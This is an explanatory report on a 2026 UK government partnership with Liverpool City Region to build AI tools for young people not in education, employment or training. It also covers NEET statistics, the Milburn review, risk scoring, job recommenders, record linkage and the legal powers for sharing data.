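# The UK government's AI partnership with Liverpool City Region to guide young people into work

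## What the government and Liverpool City Region agreed

On 20 November 2026 the UK government and the Liverpool City Region Combined Authority agreed a 12-month partnership to build AI tools for young people who are out of work and education, or at risk of it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, made the agreement with Steve Rotheram, the region's elected mayor. Work begins in January 2027, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government’s top AI engineers to help Liverpool’s young people into work* (2026). Engineers from the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a central government unit, will then work day to day with local staff inside the Combined Authority and its six councils: Halton, Knowsley, Liverpool, Sefton, St Helens and Wirral.

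The engineers will focus at first on people aged 16 to 24 who are not in education, employment or training (NEET), and on those at risk of becoming NEET. Statisticians count NEET young people as unemployed if they are looking for a job and could start one at once. They count the others as economically inactive, such as those who are not looking or could not start because they are ill or caring for a child or parent. Full-time students who want a Saturday job are not NEET, nor are people with a few hours of paid work a week, even if they want more. "At risk" has no settled definition, and the Cabinet Office did not give one, so anyone who builds a tool to find people at risk will have to decide how long a spell out of work and education counts and how far ahead to look.

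The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which records what each side intends to do and is usually not legally binding. Liverpool City Region is the first region to sign one with i.AI. Ministers present the agreement as part of their immediate response to Alan Milburn's review of young people and work.

### The parties

i.AI is the government's in-house team for building AI software. It started in the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of government. In an early post, the Incubator for AI's *Welcome to the i.AI*, its staff described a mixture of projects, some of them ministers' priorities and some their own ideas. (A Cabinet Office software team founded in 2022 had the same initials and a different name, the Incubator for Automation and Innovation, as the Cabinet Office's *About us* page records.) By July 2026 the unit had about 60 people, including engineers,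 designers and civil service strategists, and had hired most of them from outside the civil service, according to the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence's *About us* page.

i.AI's place in government has changed several times. Ministers moved it to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2024. In January 2025 they merged it with three other bodies into a new Government Digital Service, as the government's page *Incubator for Artificial Intelligence* records. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department. The Cabinet Office's fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) places the Government Digital Service in an enlarged culture department, and AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption in the Cabinet Office, but does not mention i.AI. The unit's job advert *Strategy Officer (HEO)*, which closed on 6 September, still placed it within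 the Government Digital Service.

The Institute for Government, a think tank, has criticised the result, pointing out that the AI minister now has responsibilities in two departments and neither hosts the Government Digital Service or i.AI. If that still held in November, the minister who made the Liverpool agreement does not oversee the department that employs the engineers. This may matter little day to day, but it could matter when the engineers need a department to release data, or when somebody has to decide who pays for a tool after the first year. The institute also doubts that central control alone will speed up the use of AI in public services, since the Government Digital Service struggled to carry out digital reform when it belonged to the Cabinet Office.

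The partnership's political support comes from the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, which the government launched on 24 July 2026 to direct its AI strategy and lead the adoption of AI across public services. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) names the pandemic's vaccine taskforce as a model because it had real powers and answered clearly to the prime minister. Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the AI Taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. Narayan leads it as minister and attends Cabinet. In August the government chose Ollie Ilott as the senior official in charge, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The Cabinet Office describes the Liverpool partnership as "backed by" the Taskforce but does not specify any money or staff.

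The Combined Authority handles matters that cross council boundaries, such as transport, adult skills and economic development. Rotheram has led it as elected mayor since 2017. The councils run their own services, including children's social care and support for school leavers. An engineer who wants to follow a young person's path from school to work must therefore deal with seven organisations, as well as schools, colleges and jobcentres. The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the jobcentres, issued the November announcement jointly with the Cabinet Office.

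### Why Liverpool

Rotheram said that the government had selected his region. The Cabinet Office did not explain the choice, but the region had been preparing for this kind of work. In November 2024 the Combined Authority held an AI summit for more than 300 people, where Rotheram said he wanted the region to be a national example of "AI for Good", according to the Local Government Association's *Liverpool City Region Combined Authority* case study. By this he means innovation that improves residents' lives and creates opportunities for local people and businesses. The definition is very broad, but concrete steps have followed. The Combined Authority leads a pilot of AI-assisted learning in 45 primary schools and hired Tiffany St James as the first chief AI officer in any UK region, according to Liverpool City Region's *Wanted*, a call for volunteers that closed in January 2026. St James had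 previously been the government's first head of public participation and led work on its open data site, data.gov.uk, the Combined Authority said when it appointed her.

The volunteers were for the region's own AI task force, which is separate from the prime minister's. Rotheram named its 15 members on 16 September 2026, with Nicola Hodson, a former head of IBM in the UK and Ireland, as chair. *Mayor unveils AI task force to drive 'AI for Good' ambitions* (Eichler, 2026) lists members from Alder Hey, a local NHS trust, the Hartree Centre, a public computing laboratory, and the technology company Dell. *Metro Mayor unveils region's 'exceptional' AI task force* (Hodgson, 2026) reports that accessibility, law and workforce development are also represented. Members serve for two years and receive only their travel expenses. They advise St James and the mayor on a plan for AI across health, education,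 transport and industry. Because the task force meets only quarterly, it can comment on a 12-month project but cannot supervise one.

Youth employment may have been as important to the agreement as AI. According to Public Sector Executive, Liverpool City Region was already one of eight areas in England chosen to pilot the Youth Guarantee, a £45 million support scheme for 18 to 21-year-olds, and received £5 million of the funding. The Liverpool City Region Combined Authority has also announced £8.5 million for work experience for young people furthest from the labour market. i.AI will therefore be working in a region where advisers already have programmes to refer people to.

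### Finding young people and guiding them

In the November announcement, ministers described two uses for AI without clearly separating them. The first is to identify young people who may need help. Public services each hold some information about a person, and the Cabinet Office suggests that combining it could allow advisers to spot problems and offer help earlier. The second is to help young jobseekers, or their advisers, find suitable jobs, apprenticeships and training.

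Matching young people to jobs and finding those who may need help are different tasks, and evidence that AI can do one is weak evidence that it can do the other. Someone who opens a job-matching tool has asked for help and can enter the facts the tool needs. A finding tool has to start from records that public bodies collected for other purposes, about people who have not asked for help. Its mistakes are also harder to notice. A young person can recognise and ignore a silly job suggestion, but if a finding tool misses someone, neither that person nor the adviser who might have called will know. The tool also only identifies people, and whether they end up in work depends on what the adviser can offer and whether they want it.

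Some ways of finding young people who need help don't require a forecast. Analysts could count NEET young people by neighbourhood or school without identifying individuals, and this alone would give advisers "a clearer picture of where help is needed", in the Cabinet Office's words. A council could also match a college's list of early leavers with job and benefit records to find those who appear in neither. Finding young people "at risk" does require a forecast, because a 15-year-old at school is not NEET, and an adviser who wants to reach pupils before they become NEET needs some reason to choose one over another.

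The usual software for such a choice produces a risk score, a number that estimates from records how likely a person is to become NEET. To build one, analysts fit a statistical model to data on an earlier year group whose later history they know. The model relates what the records contained at, say, age 15 (absences, exclusions, exam results) to what happened afterwards, and the analysts then apply it to today's pupils. In logistic regression, a common and simple version, the model multiplies each value by a weight, adds the results to get a sum *z*, and converts *z* into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In an invented example, a pupil with a sum of −2 has a probability of about 12 per cent. If a long absence adds 1 to the sum, the probability rises to about 27 per cent.

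Someone must choose the probability above which the service will call a young person. A lower cut-off includes more of those who will need help, but also more who would have managed without it. In practice, the number of advisers often determines the cut-off, since a service with time for 200 conversations will call the 200 people with the highest scores, whatever those scores are.

The obvious tool for guiding young people is a job recommender, software that suggests vacancies, occupations or courses to a particular person. Some recommenders compare a person's qualifications, skills and travelling distance with the text of each vacancy. Others use behaviour, suggesting jobs that people with similar histories applied for or got. Designers must also decide how to rank vacancies, for example by the chance that the person will click on the listing, get the job, or still be in it after six months.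 These criteria can produce quite different lists. School leavers are harder to make recommendations for, because a 17-year-old who has never worked has little past behaviour for the software to use.

A large language model, an AI model trained on text that can answer questions, summarise and draft, could do part of the work of guiding young people or finding those who need help. It could discuss options with a young person late at night, help with an application, or condense a long case file before an adviser's meeting. It could also search advisers' written notes for signs that somebody is struggling. It can give a wrong entry requirement as fluently as a right one, so a guidance tool would need a connection to current lists of vacancies and courses. A language model seems the most likely choice for Liverpool because i.AI has worked mostly with text so far. Its earlier tools include Redbox,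 an assistant for civil servants, and Consult, which helps departments to analyse replies to public consultations. The Government Digital Service's *Innovation and prototyping* plan would open Consult to all central departments from 2027. But the partners have not announced which kind of software they will build, and in November they were still agreeing their priorities.

### What is firm and what is open

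The Cabinet Office published some clear commitments. The partners will have data-sharing agreements and privacy assessments in place before they access or use personal information for the project. AI will assist advisers, but trained professionals will always make the decisions about a young person's support. The public will own the tools. Young people are shaping the design, and the work will follow a data and AI charter written by residents of the region.

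The pledge about advisers is the most important of these, but it covers only decisions about support. If a risk score orders an adviser's list, the adviser still decides what to offer the people near the top, but people the adviser never reaches get no human decision at all. The pledge also suits a tool for advisers better than one for young people themselves. Ministers want both, and a 19-year-old who asks a chatbot whether to leave a course may act on the answer before any professional hears of it.

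Public ownership could also take several forms. The Cabinet Office did not specify whether i.AI or the Combined Authority will own the tools, which affects who maintains them after the engineers leave. It also did not commit to publishing the code, although i.AI released Redbox openly. A publicly owned tool can still send questions to a language model run by a private company. The announcement gives no details on how many young people are involved in the design, how the partners chose them, or whether they can reject a feature.

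The government describes the more ambitious ideas more cautiously. The partnership "will explore" how joined-up information could help advisers, and AI "could" identify where a young person might need support, whereas ministers use "will" for the new tools to help jobseekers and career advisers. Read strictly, this wording commits the government to building tools for guidance, but only to exploring how to identify young people who need support. Rotheram was less cautious, saying that the partners can together identify them. The government's caution is sensible, because the partners cannot know before they start whether they can lawfully join the records or whether the joined records would predict much.

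Two further plans are tentative. The partners will explore wider uses of AI in public services, including health care, which would involve very different records and risks. The government also hopes to work with England's other mayoral strategic authorities and see whether they could use Liverpool's tools and methods.

The main text of the announcement contains no budget, number of engineers, target or evaluation plan for the project. The £2.5 billion mentioned by Andrew Western, the employment minister, is the government's investment in youth employment across the country. i.AI has about 60 people and other products to run, so it cannot send many of them to Liverpool, and those who go will have seven organisations to cover. Without a target, such as a number of young people reached or a fall in the NEET rate, the partners could reasonably call almost any working software a success.

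The lack of an evaluation plan is the more serious gap, because ministers justify the project partly by what other regions will learn from it. To learn whether a tool helps, the partners would need to know how similar young people fared without it. They could easily arrange this comparison at the start, for example by introducing the tool in three councils some months before the other three. It would be much harder once every adviser has the tool. i.AI says its engineers' specialities include evaluation, so the partners already have access to the skills they need.

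The partnership will last only 12 months, and the data-sharing agreements will take up some of that time. The Cabinet Office did not specify whether the 12 months run from the signing in November or from the start of work in January. Pupils who finish their GCSEs, the exams that most take at 16, in the summer of 2027 will move on to college, an apprenticeship or neither in September. If advisers had a working risk score by that spring, the partnership would still end only a few months after those pupils moved on, too early to know how many would remain in college or an apprenticeship a year later.

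## How many young people are out of work and education, and what the Milburn review proposed

About 959,000 people aged 16 to 24 in the UK, or 12.7 per cent of the age group, were not in education, employment or training (NEET) between July and September 2026. Of these, 363,000 were unemployed and 596,000 were economically inactive, according to Office for National Statistics (ONS) estimates reported in Business Quarter's *Youth employment challenges persist despite quarterly improvement* (2026). The total was 22,000 lower than in the previous quarter and 17,000 higher than a year earlier.

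*ONE MILLION REASONS TO ACT* (2026), by Stephen Evans, who runs the research body the Learning and Work Institute, put the rise in the number of NEET young people since the pandemic at more than 200,000. The starting figure was 782,000, or 11 per cent of young people, and the paper was written just before the latest figures came out. About two-thirds of the recent increase has been among people who are no longer looking for work, according to *A better deal*, from the left-leaning think tank IPPR. Women make up slightly less than half of the total, but Business Quarter reported that their number, 476,000, was the highest since 2015. About 335,000 of these women, or 70 per cent, were inactive, compared with roughly 54 per cent of NEET men.

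### How the ONS counts

These numbers come from the Labour Force Survey. The ONS interviews a sample of households, asks what each member has been doing, and weights the answers to match the population by age, sex and area. Because the ONS asks people directly, the survey can count a 20-year-old who claims no benefits and has no contact with public services. But the sample includes only a few thousand people in this age group, so the estimates have a wide margin of error.

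A simplified calculation shows roughly how wide the survey's margin of error is. If a simple random sample of *n* people produces a NEET rate *p*, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* at 12.7 per cent and an illustrative sample of 5,000, the margin is plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, or about 70,000 people. The real survey has a more complicated design, and households stay in it for several quarters, which makes its estimates of change somewhat more reliable than this calculation suggests. Even so, a quarterly fall of 22,000 is weak evidence of a real decline.

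The Office for National Statistics warns that its estimates are still somewhat volatile, especially those for mid-2023 and 2024 and those for small groups such as NEET young people. It improved its sampling and data collection from January 2024, and the full effect reached the estimates a year later. In August 2026 it dropped the label "in development" from these statistics, according to its *Young people not in education, employment or training (NEET), UK* (2026). The figures published that month put the number of NEET young people at 981,000 for April to June, down 30,000 from January to March.

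The split between the unemployed and the inactive is less reliable than the total. In the last quarter of 2025, the number of unemployed NEET young people rose by 45,000 while the number of inactive ones fell by 34,000, according to FE News' *February 2026 ONS* (2026). By summer 2026 both trends had reversed, so policies based on each quarter would have targeted different groups. The safer finding is that inactive young people have outnumbered unemployed ones throughout, usually by about three to two.

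### The councils' count and the Liverpool figures

English councils keep a separate count. They have a legal duty to track 16 and 17-year-olds, who must stay in some form of education or training until they turn 18. Schools and colleges tell the council who has enrolled, and council staff phone, write to or visit the rest. The Department for Education publishes each council's average for the winter months every year.

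Councils record young people who never answer or have moved away as "not known", and the department publishes that figure alongside the NEET figure because either can mislead alone. Suppose a council has 4,000 people of this age, knows that 120 are NEET and cannot trace another 200. Its recorded NEET rate is 3 per cent, but the true rate could be anything from 3 to 8 per cent. If the council then hires more staff to make calls and finds that 50 of the missing 200 are NEET, its recorded rate rises to 4.25 per cent, although nothing has changed for the young people. A tool that helped Liverpool's councils to trace people could easily have the same effect, and a minister who looked only at the NEET rate would think the tool had failed.

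The councils' count also leaves out most of the people the partnership is for. FE News reported that 891,000 of the 957,000 young people in the UK who were NEET at the end of 2025 were 18 or over. Councils usually have no duty to track people once they turn 18, apart from groups such as care leavers and some young people with special educational needs. The jobcentre will know of them only if they claim a benefit.

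The national and council counts cover different ages and months. The national count is an estimate from a sample, while the council count comes from an incomplete list of names. This means that one can't be subtracted from the other, and a council's percentage can't be compared with the national 12.7 per cent. A rate of 5 per cent among a council's 16 and 17-year-olds doesn't show that it is doing better than the country, because the figure leaves out its 19-year-olds.

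The ONS does not publish NEET estimates below the level of the UK, so it has none for Liverpool City Region. The region has about 1.6 million of the UK's roughly 69 million residents, so a proportional share of the national total would be about 22,000 NEET young people. This is a crude estimate, and the true number may well be higher, since parts of the region are among the poorest in England and disadvantage raises the risk. A local survey would need to be large to improve on it. With 150 respondents aged 16 to 24, the formula above gives a margin of error of more than 5 percentage points either way, too wide to tell a rate of 9 per cent from one of 16. Better use of ONS data cannot fix that, but joining up the records of the councils, colleges and jobcentres might.

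### What Milburn found

The government asked Alan Milburn, a former Labour health secretary, to find out why so many young people are NEET and what to do about it. He published his interim report, *Young people and work* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), in May 2026 and his recommendations on 17 November, three days before the Liverpool agreement.

In May Milburn argued that the nature of the problem had changed. Six in ten NEET young people have never had a job, up from four in ten in 2005. Over the past decade the proportion who say they are NEET because of a work-limiting health condition has grown by 70 per cent, and more than four in ten of those with a disability now give mental health as their main condition. Nearly 80 per cent of young people who became inactive because of their health in the three years before the pandemic had not returned to work or education more than two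 years later.

Milburn focused as much on employers as on young people. Entry-level jobs have become scarcer and more demanding, and the number of young people starting apprenticeships has fallen by over 40 per cent. Governments have mostly tried to make young people more employable through training, help with CVs and pressure to search for work. He thought these measures were worthwhile but not enough, because better-prepared applicants will still fail if there are too few jobs. As evidence, he noted that 15 per cent of NEET young people have a degree.

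Among people aged 18 to 24, the NEET rate is 15.6 per cent in the UK and 6.1 per cent in the Netherlands. Clegg and Cominetti (2026), in *Can Milburn rise to the scale of Britain's NEETs challenge?*, attribute the UK's high rate more to low participation in education than to low employment. Torsten Bell, a Labour MP, combines the two explanations in *Three charts that explain the Milburn Review* (2026). He points out that the employment rate for 16 to 24-year-olds fell from over 62 per cent in the early 2000s to about 51 per cent at the 2024 election, and that the UK also does much worse than other European countries at keeping people in education and training after 16. If the shortage is of suitable courses, a guidance tool that lists only vacancies will miss the better option for many of its users.

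Milburn's diagnosis of the problems with records and early warning is close to the case ministers now make for the Liverpool project. He complained that public bodies do not share data and that nobody is responsible for finding young people they lose track of. In England in 2023/24, about 314,000 people aged 18 to 24 were out of work and education and received no benefits themselves. Another think tank, Policy Connect, had treated these "hidden NEET" young people and fragmented data as a single problem in its report *Earning or Learning* (2026).

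But Milburn also wrote that schools and other services often see and record the warning signs early, and that nobody then acts. If so, services lack people with the time and the duty to respond, and a better forecast would add to the warnings they already ignore. The two complaints apply to different people. A school already knows about a 15-year-old who misses half of the school year, but there may be no service that knows about a 21-year-old who left a warehouse job and lives with parents. The case for joining records is therefore much stronger for the 21-year-old.

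Early signs are also less informative than they sound. Children who are not ready for school at age 4 or 5 are nearly three times as likely to be NEET at 16 or 17, according to the Department for Work and Pensions publication. If, for illustration, 3 per cent of the children who were ready later became NEET, about 9 per cent of the others would too. A service that flagged every child who was not ready would then wrongly flag about 91 per cent of them.

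In the foreword to his interim report, Milburn described AI as an obstacle for young people looking for work. He wrote that a young person who might once have walked into a shop and talked to the manager now faces a portal, a recorded interview or an algorithm before meeting anyone. Young people told him they had sent dozens or hundreds of applications and heard nothing. Tools that help people apply for jobs could make this worse, because easier applications mean more of them, and employers who receive more have more reason to filter them by machine.

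### What he proposed

Milburn's final report, the Department for Work and Pensions' *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (2026), sets out a ten-year programme. Its central proposal is an Opportunity and Support Guarantee, which would give every NEET young person a legal right to a route into work, education or training, with the support to take it up. Elton (2026), in *Milburn Review*, put the cost of the whole package at £5.8 billion.

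A local Youth Opportunity Service would deliver the guarantee. Each eligible young person would have one place to go, one trusted person responsible for helping them, and one plan covering work, education, health and anything else they need. They would receive a youth allowance while the service helped them, and those who could take part would have to accept the help offered. Milburn also wants a locally held fund for one-off costs, and a stronger safety net for people with severe, lifelong conditions who cannot realistically work. Pat McFadden, the work and pensions secretary, set out these proposals in Parliament on the day of publication (McFadden (2026), in *Work and Pensions Secretary statement on the Milburn review into young people*).

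*The Milburn NEET review* (Kenney, 2026) reports that schools would have a new duty to identify pupils at risk of becoming NEET, and that inspectors or officials would judge schools partly on whether pupils leave ready for work. If ministers adopt this, every school in Liverpool City Region will need a way to identify these pupils, and a risk score from i.AI would be an obvious candidate.

Milburn aims to cut the NEET rate to about 5 per cent by 2036, which would mean about 580,000 fewer NEET young people at today's population. Business Quarter reported that he recommends about 500,000 extra places in work and education by the same year, including about 170,000 jobs and apprenticeships that employers would create in return for incentives. The extra places would fall slightly short of the target even if they all went to people who would otherwise have been NEET, which is unlikely, so more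 young people would also need to fill existing places.

The promise of one trusted person is the part most relevant to AI, and it is expensive. If each adviser looked after 50 people, the country would need about 19,000 advisers to cover everyone who is NEET now, and Liverpool City Region would need about 440. Software that cut the time advisers spend on notes and searching for courses could make larger caseloads manageable, and could also give the Treasury a reason to hire fewer advisers.

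### What the government accepted

McFadden told MPs that the government supported the guarantee and legislation to back it, and accepted the case for a more personal, locally delivered system. The government's written response, *The independent Young People and Work Review* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), agreed with the report's "core principles" and promised locally led youth services from 2027, which mayors will help to shape.

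The government will set out the details in a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, in 2027, and legislation will follow. The immediate steps do not include the youth allowance, and young people will keep their current benefits while ministers consider the report. The government will develop its plans alongside reforms to special educational needs, mental health services and disability benefits, any of which could delay the plans.

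i.AI's engineers will therefore start work in Liverpool before anybody knows what the new youth service will look like. They might build a shared plan for each young person, for example, only to learn in the autumn that the White Paper gives the job of keeping that plan to a different body. There is an argument for going first, since a working tool in one region could influence the national design. In that case the engineers would do well to begin with things that any version of the service will need, such as an accurate list of local courses and vacancies.

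### Objections to the review

The Institute for Government criticised the review in *Milburn's ambitious NEETs reform vision leaves difficult questions unanswered*. Milburn had acknowledged in his foreword that no report has all the answers and that some proposals will have to change as the government learns more. That caveat is fair in a review, but it is less useful to a mayor who has to open a youth service in 2027.

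After the interim report, the Resolution Foundation's *A bold broad interim report from Milburn Review sets the stage* warned that countries with low NEET rates, such as Germany and the Netherlands, spend far more on helping people into work. It also warned that a British programme would need several departments and every level of government to cooperate. Milburn answers that failure already costs £125 billion a year. That figure estimates the cost to the whole country, so the Treasury could expect to recover far less, and the savings would arrive years after the spending.

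According to Patel (2026), in *Under a quarter of councils sign up to Milburn's NEET taskforce*, only 89 of the UK's 382 local authorities had agreed by early October to set up a local taskforce on young people out of work and education, which commits them to at least one objective and a joint plan with schools, employers and health services. Some of the others may already have similar arrangements, but a system that depends on local delivery needs all councils to take part.

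Kenney (2026) reported in *Leaders 'cautious' about 'work-readiness' standard* that school unions and other education groups urged caution over the work-readiness standard. They also objected to more testing and to asking primary schools to identify children at risk of becoming NEET. Milburn can reply that the problem starts long before 16. Given the school-readiness figures, one compromise would be to give extra help to all children who are behind at age 5, without labelling them as at risk of becoming NEET.

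Another complaint is that Milburn's final report makes no recommendations on the use of isolation rooms, the move from primary to secondary school or the possibility that exams shut some children out, according to Education Uncovered's *Milburn pulls back from deep look at pupil experience in schools*. He had raised all three in May. Software could also overlook the influence of schools. A model trained on pupils' records, which usually include absences and exclusions, will treat these as facts about the pupil even where a school's behaviour policy helped to cause them.

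The British Chambers of Commerce said that higher employment costs, which it linked to government policy, had made firms reluctant to recruit (EconoTimes' *UK Youth NEET Count Falls to 959,000 as Inactivity Nears Record* (2026)). Milburn accepted in May that tax and minimum wage rises had added to costs, but found that the increase in youth inactivity "long precedes" those rises, according to City AM's *Milburn review*. Both can be right, since a recent rise in costs could make an old problem worse.

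### How far better guidance could help

A job recommender has the most to offer the 363,000 who are unemployed, 38 per cent of the total, since they are already looking for work. Some of the inactive would welcome help too. In a survey for the review, 84 per cent of NEET young people said they wanted to find a job, education or training, so many of those who are not searching must have some wish to. Milburn estimated that only about one in five NEET young people in England receives meaningful employment support from the welfare system. *Responding to the latest NEET data, November 2026* (Vigar, 2026) reported that Emily Andrews of the Learning and Work Institute wants the government to open that support to all young people, including those who do not claim benefits. The best argument for the Liverpool project is that a large group of young people wants help and does not get it.

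However, guidance cannot treat an illness or create a bus route. Therapy may be the useful next step for someone with severe anxiety, and a list of warehouse jobs may do harm. A recommender can leave out a job that starts at 6 a.m. on an industrial estate with no early bus, which spares the applicant a wasted journey but leaves them with one option fewer. The Combined Authority runs transport policy, so it could at least use records of these failed matches to decide where a new bus service would help. Better advice will also send more people to full courses until there are more places. Andrews called for more places and welcomed a recent promise to fund colleges for every 16 to 18-year-old they teach.

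The shortage of vacancies is the most serious limit. When there are more applicants than jobs, helping one young person get a job may only mean that another misses out, which economists call displacement. Advice can still help by filling jobs faster or moving people into work they will stay in. But the number of young people who are NEET would fall by much less than the number who found work using the tool.

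Richard Kemp, a Liberal Democrat politician in Liverpool, thinks AI will make this shortage much worse and that the review misses this. In *Alan Milburn grossly underestimates the problems that will be caused by AI* (Kemp, 2026), he wrote that a major bank and a large accountancy firm had announced a combined 11,000 job losses in two months, and that both were replacing their three lowest grades of staff with AI. He ran employment projects in Liverpool's docks in the 1980s, and recalls that training helped participants but could not replace the jobs the city had lost. He wants the government to expand the economy, partly through closer ties with the European Union.

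Kemp is too harsh on Milburn, who made the shortage of entry-level jobs central to his interim report and has proposed paying employers to create more. Two announcements are also weak evidence of a general trend, and by Bell's figures youth employment fell by about 11 percentage points before AI could have had much effect. But Kemp's main point still holds. Milburn's targets run to 2036, and if firms keep removing their most junior grades, incentives will have to replace lost jobs as well as add new ones. Recommendation software that learns from the careers of past school leavers has a related weakness, because it will steer people towards the junior office jobs those school leavers got, which may be among the first to go.

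### The Youth Guarantee in Liverpool

The new service could build on the region's Youth Guarantee pilot for 18 to 21-year-olds. If the pilot's £5 million were spread across the region's roughly 22,000 NEET young people of all ages, it would come to about £230 each, which would pay for several meetings with an adviser and little else. The pilot's age limits also mean that if a tool from i.AI's project identifies a 16-year-old or a 23-year-old who needs help, the adviser will have to find it elsewhere.

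McFadden's £2.5 billion national Youth Guarantee is a much larger programme with the same name. It includes work experience, payments to employers who hire young people, youth hubs and fully funded six-month jobs for the long-term unemployed. EconoTimes reported that from April 2027, eligible young people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, will qualify for such a job after 12 months out of work instead of 18.

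The Learning and Work Institute has evaluated the first year of Full Potential, the central London pilot, and lists the evaluation alongside *Responding to the interim report of the Milburn review* (2026). A first-year study can show whether young people joined and how well local services worked together, but it is too early to show whether many participants were still in work a year after they left. Lessons from central London, with its dense transport network and large job market, may not apply in St Helens.

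The national changes will make i.AI's tools harder to evaluate. During 2027 the region will get new AI tools, a new youth service and earlier access to subsidised jobs, all within a few months. If the number of NEET young people then falls, comparing the figures before and after would not show which change was responsible. This strengthens the case for introducing the tools in some councils before others.

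## Which records could be joined, and the rules for using them

i.AI's engineers will need records before they can build anything that finds young people. Those that exist cover different ages, and each leaves some people out.

### The records and who holds them

| Record | Who holds it | Ages | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| School attendance, exclusions and results | School, with copies at the Department for Education | 5 to 16, or 18 for those who stay on | Home-educated children and, for much of it, private school pupils |
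| Special needs plans | Home council | Up to 25 | Pupils who struggle without a plan |
| Children's social care | Home council | Birth to 18, or 25 for care leavers | Families unknown to social workers |
| Tracking database | Home council | 16 and 17, or up to 25 with a special needs plan | People the council cannot trace |
| College and apprenticeship records | College or training provider, with copies in central government | 16 upwards | People who never enrol |
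| Pay | HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority | 16 upwards | People paid in cash |
| Benefit claims | Department for Work and Pensions | Mostly 18 upwards | People who do not claim |
| Health | GP surgeries, hospitals and mental health services | All | People who do not seek treatment |

School records are the most detailed. Schools record attendance twice a day, with a code for the reason for any absence. Social care records are also detailed but cover far fewer children. The *2026 to 2027 CIN Census Specification* requires every council in England to send the Department for Education information on each "child in need", meaning a child the council must by law provide with services. *The Single Data List* (2026) lists the data that councils must send to central government, and would give the engineers a useful first inventory.

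Each council runs its own tracking database and reports from it through a national system. The Department for Education's *NCCIS management information requirement* specifies what councils must report, so the region's six databases should have many fields in common. However, the department's *September Guarantee*, published on Explore education statistics, warns that some councils track young people better than others. Public Sector Executive reported that councils in England could not account for 32,100 people aged 16 and 17. North Lincolnshire lacked data on almost half of its 16- and 17-year-olds, while four councils said they knew what every young person was doing.

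The engineers will often have to choose between a local record and a national copy. A national copy includes a Sefton teenager who studies in Manchester, but it may arrive months after she stops attending. Her college's records show this within days but cover only its own students.

They should also check what already exists. In July 2026, the Department for Education added advice on using a "risk of NEET indicator" to its guidance, *Identifying and supporting young people at risk of NEET* (2025). Ministers told Parliament in December 2025 that they were investing in such tools, in better data sharing and in monitoring college attendance, according to Parallel Parliament (2025).

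### How linkage works and how it fails

Record linkage means matching the records that different bodies hold about the same person. Schools, colleges, jobcentres and the NHS each use their own reference numbers, so analysts usually have to match people by name, birth date and address.

They first put these details into a common format. Comparing every record with every other would take too long, so they then select only some pairs, for example those with the same year of birth. Software compares each pair field by field and adds up a score. If the score passes a cut-off, the software treats the two records as one person's. Staff may check doubtful pairs by hand.

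In the standard method, a field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score, where *m* is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and *u* is the probability when they belong to different people. A field that differs adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is negative. If surnames agree in 90 per cent of pairs of records for the same person and 0.2 per cent of pairs for different people, agreement adds 8.8 points and disagreement subtracts 3.3.

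In an invented example, 19-year-old Kayleigh Byrne, born on 7 June 2007, left college in Bootle, moved to Birkenhead and claimed Universal Credit. A typing error on the claim changed her birthday to 6 July. Another Kayleigh Byrne, also born on 7 June 2007, works in a shop in St Helens. The analysts compare the first Kayleigh's college record with both the benefit claim and the shop worker's pay record, using a cut-off of 15.

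| Field | Points if it agrees | Points if it differs | Her own benefit claim | The other Kayleigh's pay record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First name | +7.6 | −4.3 | +7.6 | +7.6 |
| Surname | +8.8 | −3.3 | +8.8 | +8.8 |
| Date of birth | +11.7 | −5.1 | −5.1 | +11.7 |
| Postcode | +12.8 | −1.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Total | | | 9.6 | 26.4 |

The software misses her claim and links her to somebody else's job record. She now appears to be in work, so no adviser calls her. Moving the cut-off would not help, because the wrong match scores higher than the right one, and a score of 26 would probably seem high enough that nobody would check the match by hand.

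The Department for Education already links records on a large scale for its statistics. It matched school, college, university and exam records, which removed some double counting and let it extend its figures, which had covered ages 16 to 18, up to age 21, according to Explore education statistics' *Participation in education, training and employment age 16 to 21*. It still takes its NEET estimates from the labour force survey, because education records cannot show whether someone who has stopped studying has a job. Statisticians can tolerate some wrong links and remove names because they publish totals, but an adviser needs each record linked to the right named person.

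### Why coverage thins after 18

At 15, almost everyone is on a school roll. After 18, most people appear in new records only if they enrol on a course, earn a wage, claim a benefit or see a doctor. A 20-year-old who does none of these has no recent records, so software can find "hidden NEET" people mainly by looking for those who are missing from all of them.

But a failed link looks the same. Suppose an area has 100,000 people aged 18 to 24, of whom 5,000 are hidden NEET. If the software misses the course, job or claim of 3 per cent of the other 95,000, it will add 2,850 people to the list by mistake, and more than a third of the names will be wrong. People who have moved away will lengthen the list further.

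Councils also see only part of the benefit records. Policy in Practice's *Empowering local authorities to solve the NEET crisis with better data* calls on the government to give councils Universal Credit data on households that do not have to pay council tax. The company sells software that uses such data, so it stands to benefit, but the gap does affect young adults who live in someone else's home. Linked records can produce a usable contact list. The paper reports that Haringey Council in London used the company's software to find more than 460 households with a NEET young person, then sent leaflets and followed up with calls and emails.

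Pay records would help most with the over-18s, because they would remove most people in work from the search. HMRC holds these records, and a council can't get a copy just by asking.

### Powers to share

A public body needs a legal power to pass on personal information. For teenagers, these powers are well established. The *Education and Skills Act 2008* requires councils to track 16 and 17-year-olds, and requires schools and colleges to give councils information. Section 17 lets the bodies it lists share relevant information with each other. Section 77 lets public bodies supply information about a young person to those who run support services for people aged 13 to 19, or up to 25 for those with special educational needs.

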